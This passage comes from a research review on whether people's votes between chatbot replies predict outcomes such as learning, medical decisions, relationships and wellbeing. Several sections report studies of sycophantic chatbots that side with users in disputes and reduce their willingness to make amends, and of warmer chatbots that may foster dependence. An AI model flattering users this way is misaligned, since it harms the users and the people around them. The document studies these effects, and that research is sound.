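Some effects fall on other people or build up over repeated use. The woman's sister, for example, can't vote on the reply about the quarrel. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. The chatbot replies that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is fine on its own, but over several weeks they can keep the user from facing the situation honestly. A vote on a single reply would miss this even if the user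 knew all the relevant facts.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some of the models used personal information from a survey or earlier conversations. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure, not from the personalisation. Five days is short compared with how long people use chatbots, but long enough to show that one conversation can be unrepresentative.

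Both options may also be worse than no chatbot. Suppose a man with chest pain gets two replies about heartburn, one of which explains the remedies more clearly. He votes for the clearer one and takes an antacid. Without the chatbot, he would have phoned a doctor. A "both are bad" button wouldn't help, because he likes both replies. Even a randomised trial that compared the two would miss the harm unless it included a third group without a chatbot.

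### Who decides what is good for the user

People are often the best judges of their own good, and overriding their choices is paternalistic. The woman knows her sister, unlike the researcher. If the researcher counts reconciliation as success, a reply that helps the woman leave a miserable relationship will count as a failure. A researcher who overrules her vote may be replacing her values with their own. A company could likewise justify almost any change its users dislike by claiming it is for their own good.

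For many requests this argument is right. If a couple choose between two poems for their wedding, no later outcome would show that they chose the wrong one. Readers usually know better than an evaluator which of two explanations is clearer to them, although they can find an explanation clear without understanding the subject. Someone who writes to difficult customers every week has seen how they respond, so her preference between two draft emails already reflects past results. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for summaries, retrieval and coding. For coding, this holds only when users can tell whether the program works, and people in Wen and colleagues' experiment often could not.

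The argument is much weaker when a choice depends on information the voter lacks. The man with the blood pressure tablets wants to relieve his back pain without damaging his health. Telling him about the interaction serves that aim, and he can still decide to take the ibuprofen. The argument also doesn't justify harm to other people, since the woman's right to run her own life doesn't include a right to run her sister's.

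Inconsistent preferences are harder, because a person may have all the facts and still want conflicting things. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, but that is an assumption of their model, not a finding. A person's long-term plans can be too strict, and an evening of eating chips may be worth it. Behaviour alone can't show which preference should count, so the evaluator at least has to ask the person.

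Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the chatbot carries out a request, thinks it through with them or challenges them. If the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and users could overrule it. This answers much of the objection, although Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. The people who most need a challenge may also be the least likely to choose this mode.

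An evaluator can measure outcomes without overriding anyone's choice. For example, they can report that 60% of people prefer one chatbot and that its users get along worse with their relatives a month later, and let readers decide how much each finding matters.

### Three grades of evidence

The strongest evidence connecting preference with outcomes comes from studies that assign responses at random and record both preference and outcome from the same people, as in Balepur and colleagues' experiment with step-by-step plans. Such a study can show whether the preferred response leads to better outcomes on average and whether it does so for the people who prefer it. Without random assignment, a correlation between preference and outcome may only reflect that some people had easier problems.

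Same-conditions evidence comes from studies that measure preference and outcome for the same randomised conditions but can't link the two for each person. For example, one group might vote on two chatbots while another is randomly assigned to use one of them for a month. This can show that the more popular chatbot leaves people worse off. But a single trial gives only one comparison, and it would take many trials to find out how well votes predict outcomes in general, as it did for the breast cancer surrogates. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this approach to offline tests of systems built on language models.

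Outcome-only evidence comes from randomised trials that measure what happens to people but not which response they prefer. Such a trial might find that a flattering chatbot damages relationships, but another study would have to show that people prefer flattering responses. The link between the two findings would be uncertain, because the studies may have used different models and different definitions of flattery.

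Even a careful study does not qualify for any of these grades if it examines only the conversations. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for medical chatbots, between assumptions that researchers can test with conversation data and those that they can test only with data on real-world outcomes.

Many studies that measure outcomes collect approval ratings instead of pairwise votes. Their results apply to pairwise votes only if people would favor the same replies when comparing them side by side. They might not, because flattery may be obvious next to a franker reply.

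## Checking whether preferred answers help people learn and perform

How well people perform with a chatbot, how well they perform without it and how much they think they have learned are separate outcomes, and measuring one doesn't establish the other two. For example, a student learning to program might finish nine out of ten exercises with a chatbot and believe she has learned a lot, then solve only four out of ten in an exam without it.

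All three results need a comparison group. Solving four out of ten is a success if classmates who practised from a textbook solved two. Which result matters most depends on the person's plans. An accountant who will always have the software open mainly needs to do well with it, as long as she can still spot its mistakes, while a pupil with a closed-book exam needs to do well without it. The sense of having learned matters because people act on it, for example by deciding to stop revising. It is probably the closest of the three to what a pairwise vote measures, since a student choosing between two tutors before the exam has little other evidence.

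### A plain tutor and a guarded one

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) measured all three results at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions during one term. In each session a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on their own, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

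The school places pupils in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice. The control group had its books and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but came with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer. The scores in the table combine the control group's averages with the estimated effect of each tutor, both from the preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

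| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score | What pupils believed, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% | They had done no worse and learned no less |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% | They had done significantly better |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% relative to the control group, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, an effect size of about −0.2, while GPT Tutor made no detectable difference. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that GPT Tutor's safeguards reduced a loss and did not produce a gain, although people sometimes cite GPT Tutor as a success for guarded chatbots.

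Pupils overrated both tutors, much as HALIE's crossword solvers overrated a fluent assistant. The pupils answered the survey at the end of the session, so they overrated the tutors even after sitting the exam. But their beliefs seem to put the two tutors in the right order. GPT Tutor's users thought they had done better than the control group, GPT Base's users thought they had done as well as the control group, and GPT Tutor's users did score higher in the exam than GPT Base's. If votes had followed these beliefs, GPT Tutor would have won, and an evaluator would have chosen the less harmful tutor without learning that neither improved on a textbook.

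The trial can't confirm that guess, because each class used only one tutor and nobody could compare them. It measured outcomes but not pairwise preferences, though the pupils' beliefs hint at how they might have voted.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base did harm mainly because pupils used it as a crutch. It also made many mistakes. When the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Wrong answers sharply lowered practice scores, but errors of logic, by far the more common kind, had no clear effect on how GPT Base's users did on the matching exam question. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on problems like these, which would raise practice scores but give pupils even less reason to do the work themselves.

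The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial doesn't show whether the loss would have lasted until the end of the year. It also doesn't show which safeguard protected the GPT Tutor group, since that chatbot both had the right answers and withheld them.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test on adults. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could use web search and the instructions, while the other half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

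The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The effect size was 0.74, but with 26 people in each group the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. People with the assistant were not significantly faster on average, though all of them finished the second task, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

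Unlike the Turkish pupils, these developers had some sense of how much they had learned. The group without the assistant correctly reported learning more, and some of the assistant's users wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. The developers' experience may explain the difference. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and people who have learned many libraries probably know what it feels like to understand one.

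Both groups reported enjoying the task a good deal, and the group using the assistant also found it easier. A developer who asked only whether people liked working with the assistant would have found nothing wrong. The trial rightly measured both enjoyment and learning in the same randomised participants. But they rated only the task, and the trial compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so the results don't show which of two assistants people would prefer.

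Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found that people used the assistant in very different ways. Four people had it write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four kept asking the assistant to check or repair their code. They took the longest, at 31 minutes, and scored the lowest, at 24%. Two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about the result scored 86%.

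These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able. Still, the pattern fits another of the study's findings. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors, which they had to resolve themselves, compared with a median of one for people who had it. The largest gap in the two groups' quiz scores was on questions about finding errors.

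The conditions favoured shortcuts because participants received a flat $150, were told to finish as fast as they could and would probably never need Trio again. A new employee who has to maintain the code next month has more reason to read it.

### Students who preferred the better tutor

In a third trial, researchers asked students directly what they thought of the chatbots. *The Answer Machine*, a blog review, describes this trial from a 2026 working paper by Andy Tao Li, De Liu and Teng Ye. In 12 analytics courses, 583 students practised with a search engine, standard ChatGPT or a guided version. The guided version used the same model plus a prompt of about 200 words telling it to break problems down, supply background knowledge and never give the final answer.

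Compared with the search group, students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher in practice but 4.18 points lower in a paper exam without tools. Students with the guided version scored 9.23 points higher than the search group in the exam, and the benefit remained in an assessment weeks later. The guided version therefore beat the alternative that students would otherwise have used, which GPT Tutor had not done.

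The students also said they preferred the guided version, which had produced better exam scores, and rated it more useful and better for learning. Yet they used standard ChatGPT 12.9% more often. This resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' account of somebody who keeps scrolling against their own better judgement. A company that chose between the two chatbots by usage would have picked the one that lowered exam scores, but it could have avoided this by asking students for their considered opinion.

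That is encouraging for pairwise preference, which also involves stopping to judge. But the review doesn't specify whether each student tried both chatbots, so the preference may come from comparing two groups' separate ratings. Its main text also gets the researchers' names wrong, which is a reason for caution about its finer details. If its account is accurate, the trial meets the standard for same-conditions evidence and may come close to the strongest grade.

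The average also hides differences between students. Those who already knew more of the course material gained more from the guided version. A hint helps only students who can use it, so a student who is completely lost might reasonably prefer a worked answer and could be correct to vote for standard ChatGPT.

### Tutors that raised unassisted scores

Other trials have found gains in what people can do alone. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews many of them, including one in Sierra Leone by the LearnLM Team, the group behind Google's teaching models. The review reports that 48 maths classrooms either continued as usual or used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. At the end, pupils in the Gemini classrooms did better on a test taken without AI, with an effect size of 0.26.

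That gain is slightly larger than the loss from GPT Base, and it came from two months of lessons rather than four separate sessions. Google was testing its own product, but the team had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. A bigger concern is that the main analysis covers 1,423 of the 1,763 enrolled pupils. If weaker pupils were more likely to drop out of the Gemini classrooms than the other classrooms, the analysis would overstate the gain.

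*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested a simpler kind of help, comparing hints from ChatGPT with hints from human tutors and with no help. The 274 participants worked on four areas of maths. Those who saw ChatGPT's hints had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Human tutors' hints led to smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The hints gave people something to learn from but did not solve the next problem for them, which may be why they avoided the trouble seen with GPT Base.

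University students have benefited too. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a physics course in which Kestin and colleagues' purpose-built tutor outperformed classes that used active learning, a demanding comparison because active learning is itself well regarded. The trial had a crossover design, in which students took turns with both formats. This design suits the study of preference particularly well because every student can compare the two from experience. However, the gains were immediate, so they are weak evidence of what students remembered by the end of the course. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit over a much wider range of institutions.

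All these results are about learning, not preference, so they count as outcome-only evidence. They do rule out the simple reading of the Turkish trial, that chatbots make practice easier and learning worse. The tutors that helped had been set up to teach, and a student who voted for one because it explained things well would be choosing sensibly.

Teachers' approval is another possible guide. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised LearnLM, an AI model tuned for teaching, as it helped pupils in five British secondary schools with maths. The tutors could edit or reject each message before a pupil saw it, and they approved the vast majority unchanged. As experts, they should notice if a message gives too much away, but their approval is still a prediction that the message will help. The trial also compared sessions with and without LearnLM.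 Tutors may have picked up ideas from its drafts and used them in their other sessions, which would have made the difference look smaller.

### How students use chatbots when nobody assigns them one

Researchers running a trial choose which chatbot students get and usually when they can use it, while students otherwise make both choices themselves. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to the answer. The two groups might prefer different replies from the same pair, and a win rate near 50% would hide that disagreement.

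*Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* followed students through a course and found that those who used language models for more than half of their assignments had lower average exam scores than those who used them less. Students who put more of their own thinking into their prompts tended to do better, but this advantage shrank over the semester. The paper suggests that many students changed how they used the models after seeing their exam results. If so, the preferences students express after they have some exam results should be a better guide to what helps them learn than the ones they express at the start of the course.

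Weak students may rely on chatbots because they are struggling, so a study like this can't show that the chatbots lowered anyone's marks. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) has the same problem. It uses activity logs from ALEKS, an online maths platform, and concludes that generative AI has cut both the time students spend on problems and the knowledge they gain from them. Four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and FutureEd describes the study as a working paper awaiting peer review. The main reason to take its findings seriously is that they agree with those of the Turkish trial, which assigned the chatbot at random.

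### Good medical answers that didn't reach the user

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms usually want to decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether chatbots help with that decision. The study gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios to treat as their own, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose the care they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each.

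The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time.

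Chatbot users did about as well as the control group at choosing care, but significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

Many users left out important symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only partial information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, much less often than when they were given the full scenario. Users were also poor at picking out the correct suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final answers were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions they listed being correct.

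A rater comparing transcripts could easily miss the first problem. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed on the surface of the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A rater sees only the symptoms that the user typed, so the advice to rest may look sensible, and the rater has no way to notice a question that the chatbot should have asked.

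Automated tests also missed these failures. In some cases, models scored above 80% on exam questions that matched the scenarios, while their users were right less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and they struggled with different scenarios than real people did.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones would do better on the scenarios alone. Bean and colleagues leave open whether that would help users, since most of the loss occurred in the conversation between the model and the person. A newer chatbot that asks about missing symptoms could plausibly recover much of that loss. The participants were also healthy people acting out a scenario, so they couldn't feel the headache and had no reason to be frightened by it.

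Bean and colleagues report no pairwise votes, but they asked participants afterwards whether they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely to say yes than people in the control group, even though they had done worse at naming medical conditions. Llama 3 and Command R+ users did not differ significantly from the control group on this question. The study measured approval and performance under the same conditions, but its approval rating is a loose measure because the control group was mostly rating something it hadn't used in the trial.

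GPT-4o's users may also have done slightly better than the other two groups of chatbot users. They named an average of 0.42 to 0.54 relevant conditions (95% interval), compared with 0.39 to 0.50 for Llama 3 and 0.34 to 0.43 for Command R+. A vote among the three chatbots might therefore have picked the most useful one. The control group named 0.55 to 0.67, but voters would not have had a search engine as an option.

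## Checking whether preferred conversations improve wellbeing and relationships

Bean and colleagues could check people's medical decisions against the doctors' answers, but there is no such set of correct answers for advice about a quarrel with a sister. Researchers instead ask people how they feel, how lonely they are and whether they plan to make up, then compare their responses with those of people who had a different conversation.

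The result depends heavily on what the comparison group did. If users of a well-liked chatbot end up only as well off as that group, the chatbot had no extra benefit. If they end up worse off, it did harm relative to whatever the group was doing.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the woman's two replies. They first measured how often 11 chatbots side with the user, then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

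The first part of the study used three sets of messages: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when one had sent some documents. In all 2,000 Reddit disputes, the forum had judged that the poster behaved badly. The chatbots affirmed the user's behaviour in 51% of these disputes and 47% of the potentially harmful cases.

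The paper's headline figure, that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, gives the underlying rates. On the general requests, human advisers affirmed the user 39% of the time, while the chatbots did so between 77% and 94% of the time, with an average of about 87%. That is a gap of 48 points, and the chatbots' rate was more than twice the human one. The 49 appears to be the average of the gaps for the three sets of messages, which were 48, 51 and 47 points.

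Only the first of those three gaps compares chatbots with a rate the researchers measured in people. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked posts where the verdict went against the writer, and the third set had no human answers. The rates also leave out answers that didn't clearly take a side, which made up more than half of every chatbot's answers to the general requests. When Cheng and colleagues counted clear affirmations as a share of all answers, nine of the 11 chatbots still affirmed users more than people did.

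In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit users had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either defended or blamed them, then wrote a message to someone else in the dispute. The first experiment, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The second, with 801, varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it.

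In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. One of the four kinds of conflict was leaving somebody out, such as not inviting a sibling to a party. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable or unreasonable. The table gives the estimated effects of agreement compared with disagreement, in points on a seven-point scale.

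| What people rated | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, people in the live chat felt about 25% more in the right after talking to the agreeing chatbot, and were about 10% less willing to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote to the other person, 75% of those whose chatbot had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had agreed.

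Each participant rated only one chatbot, so these are approval ratings, but they allow a rough estimate of how people might vote between the two. The confidence intervals for the live chat imply that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which makes the agreeing chatbot's advantage an effect size of about 0.33. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the agreeing chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the disagreeing one about 59% of the time, so *p* is about 59%. The effect size for willingness to repair the relationship was about −0.26, so Δ is negative.

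A side-by-side vote might narrow that lead, but there is little reason to expect a reversal, because the votes that Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed also favoured responses that agreed with the user.

### What the conflict experiments leave open

In the live chat, one chatbot was instructed to defend the user and the other to find fault, whatever the user said. The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group that talked to nobody, so it can't separate how much the agreeing chatbot reduced people's willingness to repair the relationship from how much the disagreeing one increased it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement.

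None of these experiments tested a reply designed to work like the woman's second one, which was kind but asked about her sister's side. People might like such a reply more than the disagreeing chatbot's and still be willing to apologise. If so, a developer could remove most of the harm while losing little approval.

The agreeing chatbot was realistic for its time. When the researchers gave the same conversations to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed users' behaviour about as often as the agreeing chatbot did. The disagreeing chatbot was much less like the chatbots people would have used in practice.

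Repairing a relationship is also not always the right aim. Reddit users had judged the imagined disputes, and though they could be wrong, they had no stake in the outcome. The researchers had no such judgment for the real conflicts. They deliberately chose situations in which either side might have a point, and heard only one person's account of each. Some people who saw no need to apologise may have been right, and the disagreeing chatbot may have persuaded others to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

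Finally, people answered the questions immediately after the conversation. The experiments therefore show that agreement changes what people intend to do about a conflict, but not whether they later get on worse with the other person. People might not act on their intentions, because a sister might phone first or the woman might calm down by the weekend. Even so, the live chat comes close to the strongest grade of evidence, though it used approval ratings instead of votes and didn't measure later outcomes.

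Two further results help explain why a user's own vote would be unlikely to reveal the problem. Participants who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more and rated it more highly than those who believed an AI had. But the reply's supposed source made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a lower rating did not mean the reply had influenced them less.

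People also had trouble recognising that the chatbot was on their side, and someone who mistakes agreement for impartiality has no reason to allow for it when voting. In the preprint's analysis of what participants wrote after the live chat, 7% of those who used the agreeing chatbot volunteered that it was objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who used the disagreeing one. Yet the agreeing chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten of its messages.

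### Four weeks with a warmer or cooler chatbot

Measuring how long people go on liking a chatbot takes more than one conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to one for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied what happens when a chatbot's replies are meant to build a relationship with the user.

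They varied this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations while it writes. Adding the vector made Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, joke more, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in being close to the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. By changing how much they added or subtracted, they produced five versions, from −1 (coolest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (warmest). In a separate test with 297 people, the chatbot came across as warmer at each step and hardly less coherent.

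The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy debates, and to use a chatbot that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people talked to one of the chatbots once and answered more questions a month later. The researchers recruited both samples from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so differences between the trials are weaker evidence than differences within them.

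The next table compares the warmer versions with the cooler ones over the whole month. The first six rows are in points on 0–100 scales, and the last two are effect sizes.

| What people reported | Warmer minus cooler |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
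| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 |

The extra warmth made users find the chatbot more appealing but not more useful, so the result of a vote would depend on how the question was worded. Asking which chatbot was more engaging would have favoured the warmer ones, while asking which was more helpful would probably have produced a near draw. If asked which was better overall, each voter would have to decide how much weight to give engagement and helpfulness.

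The warmer chatbots' appeal also faded. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. The warmer chatbots' ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session, while the cooler ones' rose by about 0.19 as people got used to them. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the difference would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions.

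Developers usually collect votes on first encounters, when the warmer chatbots' lead was largest. For this pair of styles, early votes would have favored the one that people still found more engaging a month later, but would have greatly exaggerated the difference. A reward model trained on such votes would reward warmth according to its appeal on the first day, without accounting for how users came to like the cooler chatbots more with practice.

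Even in the short term, people liked the version at +0.5 most and reacted less well to the warmest one, perhaps because a chatbot that claims to have lived a life seems false to them. Kirk and colleagues had another language model score 100 existing chatbots for warmth. The median chatbot released in 2025 scored about +0.28, already some way towards the most popular level.

### Liking and wanting

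Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but someone may check their phone every few minutes and hardly enjoy anything on it. A vote taken after a conversation mostly measures liking, and a count of return visits mostly measures wanting. Neither measures whether the visits do the user any good.

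Kirk and colleagues argue that liking and wanting diverged in their trial. People's enjoyment of the warmer chatbots declined over the month, while their sadness when conversations ended increased faster than it did among users of the cooler chatbots. People's feeling of being understood declined in every group, and fastest with the warmer chatbots, though it should have increased if their relationships with the chatbots had been deepening.

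Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Some of it may have been ordinary regret that a pleasant paid routine was ending. At the end of the study, 44% of people also chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Those who had talked to the chatbot for a month were about twice as likely to do so as those who had talked to it once. But overall, users of the warmer chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than users of the cooler ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse for doing so.

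The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of them, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependence. If both trends were random noise, about a quarter of people would land in each of the four groups, so the 23% isn't alarming by itself. The difference between conditions is better evidence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warmer chatbot instead of a cooler one, one more showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one in 11.

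These are early signs, not a diagnosis. The trial did not show that anyone was neglecting work or friends to spend a few minutes a day with a chatbot. The evidence that the warmer chatbots made people want more AI companionship is stronger, because it comes from comparing randomised groups and adjusts for what people wanted at the start. A single conversation with a warm chatbot had no such effect a month later.

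### No gain in wellbeing, and no general harm

Before and after the four weeks, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined these into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Warmth made no detectable difference to either. The 95% interval was −0.05 to 0.05 for emotional health and −0.02 to 0.10 for social health, which rules out all but a very small average effect.

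This is good evidence that, on average, the more appealing chatbots neither improved nor harmed people's wellbeing more than the less appealing ones did. It covers only four weeks of short conversations between ordinary adults and the chatbots, and an average can hide a few people who did badly.

People who discussed emotional and personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (effect size −0.06). They also found their conversations more engaging at first and came to rely on the chatbot more. A company that looked only at early ratings and reliance would have concluded that emotional conversations served users better.

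But that difference doesn't show that talking about feelings left people worse off. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed emotional topics for a month did about the same, while those who discussed policy did slightly better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. This explanation is tentative because people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials. The paper also gives the advantage of policy talk as 0.09 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. The estimate is so close to the lower bound that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

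Right after each conversation, users of the warmer chatbots reported a mood about 2.5 points more positive than users of the cooler ones, adjusting for how they had felt beforehand, but this advantage shrank over the month. An evaluator who used mood at the end of a conversation as a measure of wellbeing would have found a benefit that did not appear in the monthly questionnaires.

### Advice that people followed

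The woman wanted advice from the chatbot rather than company, and if the advice works, her wellbeing might improve however she felt about the conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, examined what happens after people receive such advice. They recruited 2,302 people in Britain, who chose health, careers or relationships as their subject. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o. A randomly chosen control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests.

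Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. Discussing a personal problem therefore raised the rate by about 16 percentage points, and the often-quoted 75% doesn't separate this effect from people's general tendency to act on friendly suggestions. These figures are also self-reported, and some participants may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had.

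People were not much more careful when the problem was serious, and 62% of those with the most severe problems still reported following the chatbot's advice. The advice was mostly safe, though the researchers had added a filter that caught harmful messages before anyone read them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, mental health and life satisfaction into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, which is unsurprising because problems are less cheerful to talk about. By the follow-up, the difference had gone (estimate −0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). The researchers write in their summary that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but this was relative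 to the hobby group. In their discussion section, they say that the conversations gave people a temporary lift.

Judging the advice by people's approval would have made it look more beneficial. When the researchers asked whether the advice had made people feel better, those who had followed it scored it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The hobby group showed the same difference. People who act on a suggestion tend to believe it helped them, whether it concerns their personal lives or their hobbies, so their later satisfaction is not much better than a preference vote for judging whether personal advice has a special benefit.

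The trial found no lasting advantage for discussing a problem over discussing a hobby. It can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because every participant talked to a chatbot. Wellbeing in both groups was back near its starting level at the follow-up, which suggests neither conversation had much effect.

The advice may still have been useful. Twenty minutes with a sensible friend might not change anyone's score on a depression questionnaire three weeks later either. A person who asked how to word a job application may have written a better one without being happier a month later. General wellbeing scores, like votes, can miss the specific thing that someone asked for, and the trial did not measure whether people's problems were any nearer to being solved.

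Half of the people who discussed a problem used a version of the chatbot that could see their personal details and earlier answers. Of these, 77.7% followed the advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. Their wellbeing at the follow-up was also slightly better, by 0.05, but no better than the hobby group's. Luettgau and colleagues think that the personal details offset some of the negative effect of dwelling on a problem rather than providing a separate benefit.

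Two of the researchers had links to Limbic, which makes AI for mental health services and could gain from evidence that general chatbots don't improve wellbeing. However, most of the researchers worked for the UK government, and the trial's main comparison is simple to check.

### Repeated advice and other people

The woman voted on one conversation, but she may return to the chatbot whenever her family annoys her. In the five-day trial at Google DeepMind, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing their personal relationships with a chatbot, on topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. Over the week, they found the chatbot more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and became more willing to accept its advice.

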